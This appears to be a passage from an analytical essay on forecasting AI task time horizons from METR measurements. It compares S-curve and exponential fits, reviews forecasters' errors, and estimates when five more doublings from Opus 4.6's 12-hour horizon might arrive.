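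Opus 4.5's estimate was already above that ceiling, but its interval extended well below it. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval was 5.3 hours, so the simple S-curve was wrong almost as soon as it appeared.

The curve had looked so good partly because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes. The longest horizon in their data was about 32 times GPT-4's, so the same percentage error counted about a thousand times as much for the newest model as for GPT-4. The curve therefore followed the last few models closely, and the earlier years had little effect on it. METR's exponential trend uses logarithms, which give equal percentage errors equal weight.

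Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They also proposed a second model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by an S-curve for reasoning. It put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, so growth could continue for longer.

No general plateau had appeared by November 2026. That month, METR published new results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Progress was weaker where success depends on judgement.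 For example, METR asked AI models to design new tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A trend measured on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

Continued exponential growth is evidence against a ceiling at a few hours, but it doesn't rule out a higher ceiling or a slower exponential. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year. Its forecast, which has a year left to run, was that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of computing spending.

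Forecasters who expected the trend to continue also made errors, but in the other direction. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra considered this much too low and expected more than 100 hours. The top of the original range was 2.7 times the bottom, about the same ratio as in METR's interval for Opus 4.5 when that interval is scaled down to 60% coverage. The range was therefore only wide enough to cover the error in measuring one AI model's time horizon, and allowed almost no room for a change in the growth rate.

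### Five more doublings

Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Five doublings would raise that to 384 hours, or a little over two months of full-time work. This would take 20 months at four months per doubling, until October 2027, or 35 months at seven months per doubling, until January 2029.

The table sets that 15-month gap beside the sampling error in METR's own estimates.

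| Trend | Months for five doublings | 95% sampling interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 32 | 27 to 37 | 10 |
| Since 2023, expanded tasks | 21 | 18 to 26 | 9 |
| Since 2024, expanded tasks | 15 | – | – |

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to doubling times of four and seven months. The two arrival times are each 7.5 months from their average, so uncertainty about the rate contributes a variance of 56. The sampling intervals correspond to standard errors of about 2.4 months, which contribute a variance of about 6. Uncertainty about the rate makes up nine tenths of the total variance. With METR's unrounded figures for the first two rows, the gap between the arrival times shrinks to 11 months, and uncertainty about the rate accounts for about five sixths of the variance.

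These calculations treat the starting level of 12 hours as exact. Its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, which adds 15 months of uncertainty at the faster rate. Fitting a trend to several AI models reduces this error only partly, because the models all took the same test. For five doublings, the error in the starting level could matter as much as the choice between the two rates. For ten doublings, the gap between the rates grows to 30 months, while the error from the starting level stays at 15 months.

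Both dates also depend on the rate not changing again. If horizons doubled every four months for a year and every seven months after that, the fifth doubling would come after 26 months, in April 2028. That is between the dates given by the two constant rates, but a later speed-up could bring the fifth doubling before October 2027, and if horizons plateaued, it might never happen.
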